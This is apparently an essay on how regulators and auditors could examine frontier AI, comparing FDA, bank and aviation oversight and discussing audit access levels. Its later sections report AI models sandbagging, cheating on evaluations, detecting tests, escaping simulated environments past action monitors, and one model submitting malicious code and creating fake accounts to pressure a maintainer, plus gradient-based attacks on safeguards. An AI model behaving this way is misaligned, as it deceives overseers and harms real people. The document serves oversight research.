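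About 96 per cent of the AI devices on the FDA's public list took the 510(k) route. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counts 1,247 devices, of which 1,195 used 510(k), 36 used De Novo and 16 used premarket approval. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports on a study of the list to the end of 2025, which found 1,376 of 1,430 devices in the 510(k) group.

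That share doesn't prove that the reviews are lax, because most of these products help a radiologist read an image, and the radiologist still makes the diagnosis. The thin clinical evidence is a better reason for concern. The regulatory affairs society RAPS (2025) describes a study of the quality of the public evidence for the 903 AI devices authorised up to August 2024. About a quarter of the devices had no clinical performance study, according to their public summaries, and very few of the studies done on the others were randomised trials. The FDA may have seen more evidence than it published, but a hospital choosing a product has only what was published.

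In 2025, Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues found that 60 of 950 AI medical devices had been recalled. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation. A recall may involve only a small software correction, but a clinical study had a fair chance of catching an error that shows up in the first year of ordinary use.

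### Approving a model's changes in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a hip implant better than a model whose developer wants to retrain it every few months. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

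The plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. A company might plan to retrain its chest X-ray model on images from new scanners, and promise to release the new version only if it still finds at least 92 per cent of collapsed lungs in a test set that the developers cannot use for training. The FDA examines the test and the pass mark once, then the company applies them itself. According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA issued its final guidance on these plans in August 2025.

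An auditor of a frontier model could use the same idea, since the model may change before the audit report is finished. The auditor would approve the tests that each later version has to pass, rather than certify one version, and would return if a version fails a test or the developer makes a change outside the plan. But the plan covers only changes somebody foresaw, and the developer grades its own tests, so the auditor would need to repeat a few of them.

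Planning is harder for a company that builds on another laboratory's model, because it cannot control what the laboratory changes. The FDA has rarely applied this system to generative AI so far. None of the 1,614 devices on its list as of September 2026 used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

### How banks validate their models

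Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, detect fraud and estimate losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance (SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve) on managing the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. Under the guidance, banks were to have people independent of the developers validate each model, with more rigour for the important ones, and review it at least once a year. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third main federal bank regulator, adopted the guidance in 2017 (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

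The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 and withdrew several related documents, including the OCC's handbook for examining model risk (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), the rigour of validation generally depends on the model's approach, use and materiality. Materiality combines exposure (how much of the business relies on the model's output) and purpose. A model that the bank needs to meet a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier than one it uses for convenience.

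Suppose one model predicts defaults on $40 billion of mortgages and another predicts how much cash the bank's machines will need. If the first underestimates the default rate by half a percentage point, and the bank loses half the value of each defaulted loan, the unexpected loss is $100 million (40 billion × 0.005 × 0.5). A bad forecast from the second leaves some machines empty. The bank might simply list the cash model and monitor whether it becomes more important, but it should validate the mortgage model in three ways:

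- **Conceptual soundness.** Validators examine the design, the assumptions and the choice of data.
- **Outcomes analysis.** They compare predictions with what happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** They check whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

Outcomes analysis can't easily show a bank whether the applicants its model rejected would have repaid, because the bank's own records cover repayment only by people it lent to. The CV-screening tool has the same problem, because an employer learns how well people work only if it hires them.

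A bank decides which of its models are material, and examiners can review that decision. They can ask for the list of models, the validation reports and the underlying data, and then talk to the people who did the work. OCC examiners can legally make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its staff under oath, even without a complaint or suspicion of wrongdoing.

However, the 2026 guidance gives examiners fewer grounds for criticising a bank. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, sets no fixed interval for reviews, and does not expose a bank to supervisory criticism just for ignoring it. Examiners can still act if poor model management breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap other recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, warning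 that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

Banks often buy models from vendors that won't disclose the code, data or method. Banking regulators' guidance says a bank should still understand how the product works and have someone validate it. A large bank can make this a condition of the purchase. A job applicant rejected by a vendor's model has no such role in examining it, because she isn't the vendor's customer.

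### Generative AI in banks

The US bank regulators' April guidance covers traditional statistical models and simpler kinds of AI, but excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the law the FDA applies, novel devices start in the strictest class. The bank regulators instead chose to wait. They left banks to govern generative and agentic AI through their ordinary risk management, and promised to ask the industry for information about its use of AI.

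Examiners acted before the results were available. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported that they had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for its members' examiners. The same month, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argued that examiners already had some of the tools they needed.

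On 4 November the OCC published its own framework for examiners, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the term a recent executive order uses for what the government used to call artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) asks examiners to consider what would happen if a system failed, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, and places less weight on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts, whereas a compute threshold would rank the model as riskier.

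The OCC framework has sixteen components, including permitted uses, testing, vendors and recovery from failures. Under permitted uses, a bank might record what an agent may do, which data and systems it may access, and when a person must step in. Examiners can compare that record with the agent's actual permissions without examining the model. The framework guides examiners' questions but, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses, it creates no enforceable requirements.

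The Bank of England's equivalent is supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024. It also has banks sort their models into tiers by materiality and complexity and validate the higher tiers more rigorously. It was written for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold, so whether it applies depends more on a bank's reliance on models than on its size. The US guidance covers only models that produce "quantitative estimates" and excludes generative AI, whereas SS1/23 also covers models with qualitative outputs, such as text, and has no such exclusion. A British bank would therefore struggle to argue that a chatbot it uses to assess borrowers falls outside its model risk rules. The bank must also name a senior manager responsible for those rules.

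### Software levels in aviation

DO-178C is the standard that manufacturers and aviation authorities use for aircraft software. It sets five levels, based on the worst thing that could happen if the software failed. The manufacturer assesses the possible failures and proposes a level, which applies only if the authority accepts it.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of which someone independent must check |
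|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slight inconvenience or extra work | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

An objective is something the manufacturer must achieve and document, such as tracing every piece of code back to a requirement. Levels A and B have almost the same number of objectives and differ mainly in how many need an independent check. Testing also gets stricter. It must run every statement in the program at least once at level C, and at level A the manufacturer must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For a decision with ten conditions, that takes at least 11 tests, compared with 1,024 (2¹⁰) to cover every combination.

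The standard concentrates on how the company develops its software because testing the finished product cannot prove that it is safe enough. Aviation authorities want a catastrophic failure to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To show that with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone, an engineer would need about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Tests of an AI model, like random samples of logs, can miss rare, severe failures, so the examiner also has to look at how the developer built and controlled the model.

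DO-178C works poorly for machine learning, though. A programmer can trace a line of code to the requirement it meets, but nobody can do that with a single weight in a neural network. The network's behaviour comes from its training data, so an examiner has to judge whether those data cover the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

### How EASA decides what to check itself

The DO-178C level determines how much work the manufacturer does. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decides separately how much of that work to check, through what it calls its level of involvement.

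EASA and the applicant first divide the certification work into items, such as the evidence that one flight-control computer meets its software requirements. For each item, EASA estimates how likely it is that the applicant has failed to meet a requirement without anyone noticing, based on the design's novelty and complexity and the past performance of the applicant's design organisation. It then considers how badly an unnoticed failure could affect safety, and uses both judgements to place the item in one of four risk classes. EASA leaves the checking to the applicant in the lowest class, while in the highest its specialists read a large share of the data and take part in tests.

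The applicant proposes the answers, but EASA decides. Even a safety-critical item can be placed in the lowest class if its design is familiar and simple and the company has an excellent record. This is sensible because specialists are scarce and learn little by rechecking a proven design from a reliable team. US discovery has no equivalent factor for a party's record, although a judge who has caught a party hiding documents will probably be less patient with its next objection.

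A frontier AI developer would warrant close scrutiny under EASA's method. Its newest model is novel and complex almost by definition, and the company has a short record, which in some cases includes agents breaking out of test environments. An AI regulator using this method would do most of its checking at a few laboratories and very little on later products built on a well-understood model.

### EASA's proposals for AI

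EASA is still writing its AI rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU AI Act. These set general requirements, which a second proposal will connect to existing aviation law. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft technical guidance on advanced automation and reinforcement learning, with comments due by 12 August.

The draft system sorts AI by how much authority it has. At level 0, the AI only gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision. At level 1, it assists a person. At level 2, it makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight, and at level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention. The applicant must also produce more or less evidence depending on how severe a failure would be. In DO-178C, by contrast, the level depends on severity alone.

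In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies the same principle to AI tools that companies use in their own work. A tool may need no approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but if people rely on that output in safety-related work without checking it, the tool needs approval to a standard that matches the risk. By that test, the recruiter who reads every CV in the order the software suggests is not checking independently, because the ranking influences how they read. EASA adds that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

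At first, EASA will also limit how critical an AI system's function can be, and it will not allow a certified system to keep learning in service. Developers must retrain the model offline and release updates through a controlled process. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as objecting to any rule that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. The association considers black-box systems unsuitable for such work. EASA's limit partly answers this objection, but its draft still plans for a stage when no person is present. Andrew Mitchell, who runs training at a flight school, says in the same article that EASA expects no approvals at level 2 or above before 2035.

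### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

On the 737 MAX, software called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of large manufacturers carry out some certification checks on its behalf, because it has too few engineers and the manufacturers' engineers know the aircraft better. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had initially delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

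Boeing's hazard rating contributed to the failure, along with delegation. Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS as major in normal flight and hazardous in extreme manoeuvres, but never as catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Certification practice does not accept a design in which one failure can cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating should have kept a system that relied on one sensor from passing.

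Boeing then made MCAS more powerful. It raised the maximum amount the software could move the horizontal tail at a time from the planned 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA certification engineers told the inspector general that they had not known about the change. They had delegated checks on MCAS with the earlier, seemingly minor version in mind.

The people doing the delegated checks were also under pressure. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In December 2020, Congress barred the FAA from delegating findings on a critical design feature until the agency has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond.

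An examiner can reasonably let a company run many of its own tests, but should independently check the company's rating of the possible harm, since a low rating reduces every later check. The company should also have to report any change that would affect the rating, which for an AI agent would include new tools, broader permissions or less human review. EASA's level of involvement doesn't offer complete protection either, because it too starts with the applicant's proposal, and a good record can lead the regulator to look less closely at a project where the company has cut corners.

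### What standing supervision adds to discovery

The six discovery factors all appear somewhere in these systems, but no regulator gives them the weight that a US court would.

| Discovery factor | FDA | Bank supervisors | Aviation authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the issues | Sets the class, through the risk to patients | Part of materiality, through the model's purpose | Sets the software level, through the severity of a failure |
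| Amount in controversy | Not considered | Central, because exposure is often a sum of money | Not considered |
| Relative access to information | The manufacturer must supply the evidence | Examiners can enter and look | The applicant supplies evidence; the authority can attend tests |
| Resources | Lower fees for small companies | Lighter expectations for smaller banks | The authority's own shortage of staff leads it to delegate |
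| Importance of the discovery | The FDA should request only what it needs for its decision | Validation concentrates on material models | EASA looks where an unnoticed fault is most likely |
| Burden against benefit | The FDA must consider the least burdensome way to get the evidence | Rigour in proportion to risk | Four risk classes limit what EASA checks |

Of the three regulators' rules, the FDA's duty to consider the least burdensome means most resembles the proportionality test in legal discovery. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels that resemble the levels in aviation, but they grade an audit by the confidence it can support rather than by the harm a failure could do.

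Bank supervisors, unlike litigants, examine the same company repeatedly, which makes it much easier to request information they have never seen. US banks normally have a full examination every 12 months, or every 18 if they are small and well rated, and the largest have long had teams of examiners assigned to them all year. An examiner who didn't know what to ask for last year can ask this year, having learned what records the bank keeps. A bank that gives a misleading answer also has to keep it consistent with everything it says later. However, examiners who spend years with one company may come to share its views, so an AI regulator with staff at a laboratory should rotate them.

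Past results can also change the depth of the next examination. Under a procedure that took effect in February 2026, examiners checking money-laundering controls at banks with up to $30 billion in assets can rely more on satisfactory independent tests, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Continues to Reform Community Bank Supervision and Examination*. The OCC may also take enforcement action against a large bank over practices that would not lead to action against a small one, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*.

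Rewarding a clean record gives companies a reason to behave well, but a clean record is weak evidence if the checks were shallow. If an examiner has a one-in-ten chance of finding each fault and a company has five serious faults, the chance of a clean result is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. An examiner who then looks less closely will be even less likely to find the faults next time. A regulator should therefore reduce its checks only after an examination deep enough that it would probably have found any serious faults.

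In litigation, the party holding the documents often gains by stalling discovery. By contrast, a company waiting for the FDA or EASA cannot sell its product until the regulator is satisfied, so it has a strong reason to answer questions quickly and completely. It also has to show that the product is safe, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous. These requirements probably do more to overcome the company's information advantage than any power to demand documents. The threat of withholding a licence works less well on a company that is already operating. Supervisors and banks both know that closing a large bank could cause the crisis that supervision exists to prevent.

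Neither the US state laws on frontier AI nor the EU's rules on general-purpose models require a licence before release, although the European Commission can restrict a model afterwards. A release licence would come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a licence could have prevented the breach only if OpenAI had needed one before running the test.

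## Choosing what the examiner can see

An examiner can work out what access it needs by writing down the claim it has to check, listing the ways the claim could be false, and choosing the least access that would reveal each one. Every request then has a stated purpose, and a developer that objects can suggest a source that would serve the same purpose with less access.

### From a claim to a request

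Suppose the claim is that the released model is the one the company tested. If this is false, customers may learn little from the test results about what they are using. The claim is too vague to check, because a company may offer several versions of a model and change the software around it every week. A better wording would be "On 1 March, every customer who selected this model got answers from the weights the company tested in February, with the same filters in place."

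That could be false in at least five ways:

| How the claim could be false | Least access that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The company kept training the model after the tests | Hashes of the tested and released weights |
| It released a compressed copy, which is cheaper to run | The record of the conversion, and a repeat of some tests on the copy |
| It changed the standing instructions, filters or tools | The settings used in the tests and in the release |
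| It sends some customers' requests to another model | The routing rules, and test questions sent from ordinary customer accounts |
| It replaced the model after the examination | The same test questions, repeated every few weeks |

A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so two files with matching hashes are the same. The developer can calculate both hashes on its own computers while the examiner watches. A compressed copy of the model will have a different hash even if it behaves almost identically, so the examiner needs to repeat some tests on it.

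Brundage and colleagues recommend using the test questions as a statistical signature for this purpose. The examiner puts the same question to the tested model and the public one many times and compares how often each answer comes up. Suppose the tested model answers "yes" to a finely balanced question 50 per cent of the time and the public one 60 per cent. With 400 answers from each, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5/400 + 0.6 × 0.4/400)), so a gap of ten points is good evidence that something has changed. The examiner should use ordinary customer accounts, because a developer could route the examiner's account to the tested model.

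A signature can miss a loosened filter that affects only questions about pathogens, so the examiner still needs the settings. None of the five checks requires reading the weights, but some work only if the developer's settings and routing rules are genuine. If the claim has to hold even if the developer would forge them, the examiner needs records that the developer cannot alter unnoticed, and these are much harder to get.

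### What each kind of access reveals

The argument for examining more than outputs draws heavily on *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). At the time, outside audits of leading models relied mainly on black-box access, in which the auditor sends inputs and sees only the outputs. The paper compares this with grey-box access to some of a model's internals and white-box access to all of them. It treats access to the developer's records as a separate category, "outside-the-box" access.

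| Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: outputs only | Failures that the examiner's own inputs bring out | Rare failures, hidden abilities, and whether the model or a filter refused |
| Grey-box: some internals | How close the model came to a different answer | Causes that lie in the parts the examiner cannot see |
| White-box: weights and all internals | Weaknesses that guesswork would not find, and abilities that safety training suppressed | How the developer chose its data, and what its own tests found |
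| Outside-the-box: records, code and data | Why a fault arose, and which tests nobody has run | How the model behaves now |

Black-box access is enough to show that a failure exists. If a model writes working code for a cyberattack during a test, the examiner doesn't need its weights to show that it can do so. But no limited set of inputs can prove that a failure never happens. Asking a language model to explain its decision doesn't help much either, since Casper and colleagues cite evidence that such explanations often don't match the model's actual reasoning.

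Grey-box access can include the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose one model begins its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 99.9 per cent of the time and another does so 95 per cent of the time. Ten replies from each will probably all begin with a refusal, but with the probabilities the examiner can see the difference after one request.

White-box access lets an examiner attack the model more efficiently. The examiner can use the weights to calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output, and then use the gradient to find a change that defeats a safeguard. This is harder with text than with images, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. An examiner without the weights can sometimes build the attack on a model whose weights are public and then try it on the closed model. Casper and colleagues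 report that this approach produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

The examiner can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further. Researchers have removed most of a language model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples, so fine-tuning gives the examiner some idea of what a thief could do with stolen weights. Tests of the public product cannot show this.

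Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, may provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that might adjust its answers to please conservative or liberal users. An examiner who compares outputs can only report finding no such adjustment. It is stronger evidence against adjustment if nobody can tell from the model's internal state which kind of user it is talking to. But the methods are imperfect, so a failure to find this information may only mean that the examiner's tool was too weak.

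Complete access to a model's weights does not show an examiner why the developer made its choices. If the developer trained the model on ratings from an unrepresentative group of people, the developer's records may show this immediately, while tests would show only some of the resulting bias. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that their compilers had missed. Records may be more useful than weights for answering questions about causes, and they are often easier to protect.

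### Hidden and inflated abilities

Research since 2024 has supported the case against relying on outputs alone, but it has also exposed weaknesses in the deeper methods. One worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging in a game published in December 2025. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify which ones did.

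The second team could not do so reliably. Tests of outputs failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Training the models on correct answers brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This is a serious problem for an examiner who wants to accuse a model of deception, but hardly matters to one who only needs to know how capable the model is.

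A score can also be too high, because a model may appear to complete a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. An examiner who gets only the scores can't tell cheating from real success, but one who gets the full record of what the model did may be able to.

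### Models that suspect a test

Many models now recognise that they may be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, covers tests the institute ran before models' release. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of the runs in one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found this ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

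Output tests are useful only if a model behaves roughly the same way in the test as in use. Suppose an examiner thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that a safe model passes the test 95 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 20 per cent. A pass then raises the chance that the model is safe from 50 to 83 per cent (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.20)). But suppose the dangerous model recognises nine tests in ten and copies the safe model's behaviour whenever it does. It then passes 87.5 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20), and a pass raises the chance of safety only to 52 per cent. If the model always recognises a test, repeating that test gives no further evidence that the model is safe.

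A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently because of it. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases in which test awareness shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026) recounts in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company found such a link in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic did not report how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, a reader cannot tell how far to discount the audit.

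A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task.

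OpenAI's evidence complicates this. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for did, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the results substantially in opposite directions. So an examiner can't simply mark test results down on the assumption that models behave better in tests.

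The same uncertainty arises when a model behaves badly. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, which AISI (2026) describes, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

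In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that examiners treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning dismisses the situation as unreal. That seems right, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage.

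XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they were aware of the test. Outputs alone cannot settle this, since either cause would produce the same good behaviour.

An examiner with deeper access can try to find out whether a model behaves better because it recognises a test. The examiner can read the model's reasoning, or weaken the internal signals associated with test awareness and see whether the behaviour gets worse. When Anthropic weakened these signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. The examiner can also compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, which requires usage logs rather than weights.

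Reading a model's reasoning may become less useful. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from models' written reasoning. But according to 凤凰网, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition maths student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when instructed to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

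Monitoring only an agent's actions also has limits. AISI asked models to break out of simulated test environments while a monitoring program checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs (0.45 × 0.36). The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

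Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. An examiner should therefore not depend on a single source, and should expect to recheck methods that worked on last year's model.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues build these differences in access into their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade the confidence an audit can support.

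| Level and duration | Access | Methods | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited:** a few weeks to a few months | Outputs and written reasoning from several versions of a system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; interviews with key staff | Abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment |
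| **AAL-2, moderate:** months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; computing records; interviews across the company | Repeating some of the company's tests; looking for sandbagging; checking that the released model is the tested one | Sloppy safety work; cherry-picked results; failure to follow policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
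| **AAL-3, high:** several years | White-box access to all models; training data; staff communications about safety; authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; tampered monitoring systems or hardware |
| **AAL-4, very high:** continuous | Tamper-evident logs from all systems; short-notice visits to facilities; several independent audit teams | Hardware checks; unannounced inspections; attacks on the verification system itself | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in long-trusted cryptography |

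The lower two levels differ most in how much the auditor relies on the company's word. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, so it would usually accept that the released model is the one that was tested. An AAL-2 auditor would check this, because it uses the company's documents to save time but bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it has gathered itself.

At both levels the auditor assumes that the company is not trying to deceive it. AAL-3 mostly drops that assumption, but Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. They modelled AAL-4 partly on the verification of arms control treaties. It might be needed, for example, if the United States and China agreed on safety standards and neither trusted the other to keep them.

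They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. As an illustration, they suggest that a leading developer might be one that has produced, within the past year, a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. They do not say which companies should face the higher levels, partly because nobody can yet carry out such audits. In January 2026 they thought that, with enough investment, AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027.

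Practice has changed unevenly since then. AISI reads models' reasoning and tests some of them before release with their safeguards switched off, which matches or exceeds much of the model access at AAL-1. Outsiders have also begun to examine how companies oversee their own agents. Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring but had not verified the company's later fixes.

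The Hugging Face investigation does not fit neatly into any level. The investigators worked inside OpenAI, which goes beyond a typical AAL-1 audit, but they had only six days and could not query the main model, even though AAL-1 would allow it. No published examination appears to combine everything AAL-2 requires. Auditors already know how to repeat a company's tests and interview its staff, so the main obstacle is probably agreeing on access and confidentiality.

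### The model, the product and the organisation

An examiner also has to choose what to point its access at. It can examine the model, the product built around the model, or the organisation that runs both. Gomez and colleagues compare audits at these three levels:

- **Model.** The audit gives the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards.
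- **System.** The auditor checks whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in live conditions. Ordinary IT and security auditors can do much of this, and the findings last longer.
- **Governance.** The auditor checks who can approve or stop a release and whether warnings reach them. This costs least and stays valid longest, but it provides no direct evidence of what the model can do.

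An examiner who covers only one of these can report a true finding that misleads people. Suppose an auditor tries for a month to misuse a company's public model and fails, because the company checks users' identities, limits their requests and watches for abuse. The auditor correctly reports that the product resists misuse. But the company stores the weights on a poorly protected research server, so the audit misses its greatest risk. Brundage and colleagues call this a boundary mismatch, and note that thieves have stolen AI research secrets from at least two leading companies.

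The CV-screening tool could mislead people in a similar way. Suppose an auditor finds that an older applicant ranks 20 places lower than an identical younger one in a pool of 2,000. That is a shift of 1 per cent, which the vendor might reasonably call small. But one employer shows its recruiters only the top 50, so an older applicant who would otherwise have ranked in the last 20 of those places, from 31st to 50th, drops off the list. The auditor's figure is correct but understates the harm because the auditor never looked at how employers use the ranking.

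Better access to the model would not have prevented either error. The laboratory's auditor needed to know where the company keeps its weights, and the vendor's auditor needed one employer's settings. When an examiner lists the ways a claim could be false, it should therefore include some outside the model. If it decides not to investigate them, it should say so next to the finding, so that readers do not assume the finding covers them.

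### Arguments against deeper access

For some claims, deeper access adds very little. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum and lists its advantages: the same test works on any kind of model, the auditor can try situations that have not yet arisen, and the results match how the system would behave in practice. Goyal and colleagues' experiment supports this view, since extra queries helped more than access to the internals in measuring the gap between two groups.

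An examiner who looks for the least sufficient access will often reach the same answer. But test results don't reliably match a model's real behaviour when the model can recognise a test. A small classifier that scores CVs can't detect whether an applicant is real, but a tool built on a large language model might treat 300 obviously invented CVs differently from genuine ones. The auditor can make the CVs more realistic and compare the results with a sample of the tool's past rankings before it considers asking for the model's weights.

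Few examiners can make good use of a model's internals. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to analyse a large model thoroughly, and an examiner who obtains weights it can't interpret takes on a serious security duty without any benefit. This is a good reason to refuse some requests for weights, but a weaker reason to refuse everything beyond outputs, because a competent auditor can compare settings, read transcripts, repeat a test with the filters off and interview the engineer who ran it, all without interpreting the weights.

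The developer can also help by sharing its code. Setting up a fine-tuning test can take weeks or months from scratch, but far less time with the developer's code. Alternatively, the examiner can specify an analysis and watch the developer's engineers run it. The examiner must then trust the engineers to run it honestly, which is acceptable at AAL-2 but not in an audit meant to detect deception.

Companies may also use the levels as marketing labels. An AAL describes confidence in a conclusion, which may be unfavorable to the company. If an AAL-2 audit found that a company's safeguards were poor, the company could still truthfully advertise that it had undergone an AAL-2 audit. A company might also seek a higher level by offering deep access to its safest product.

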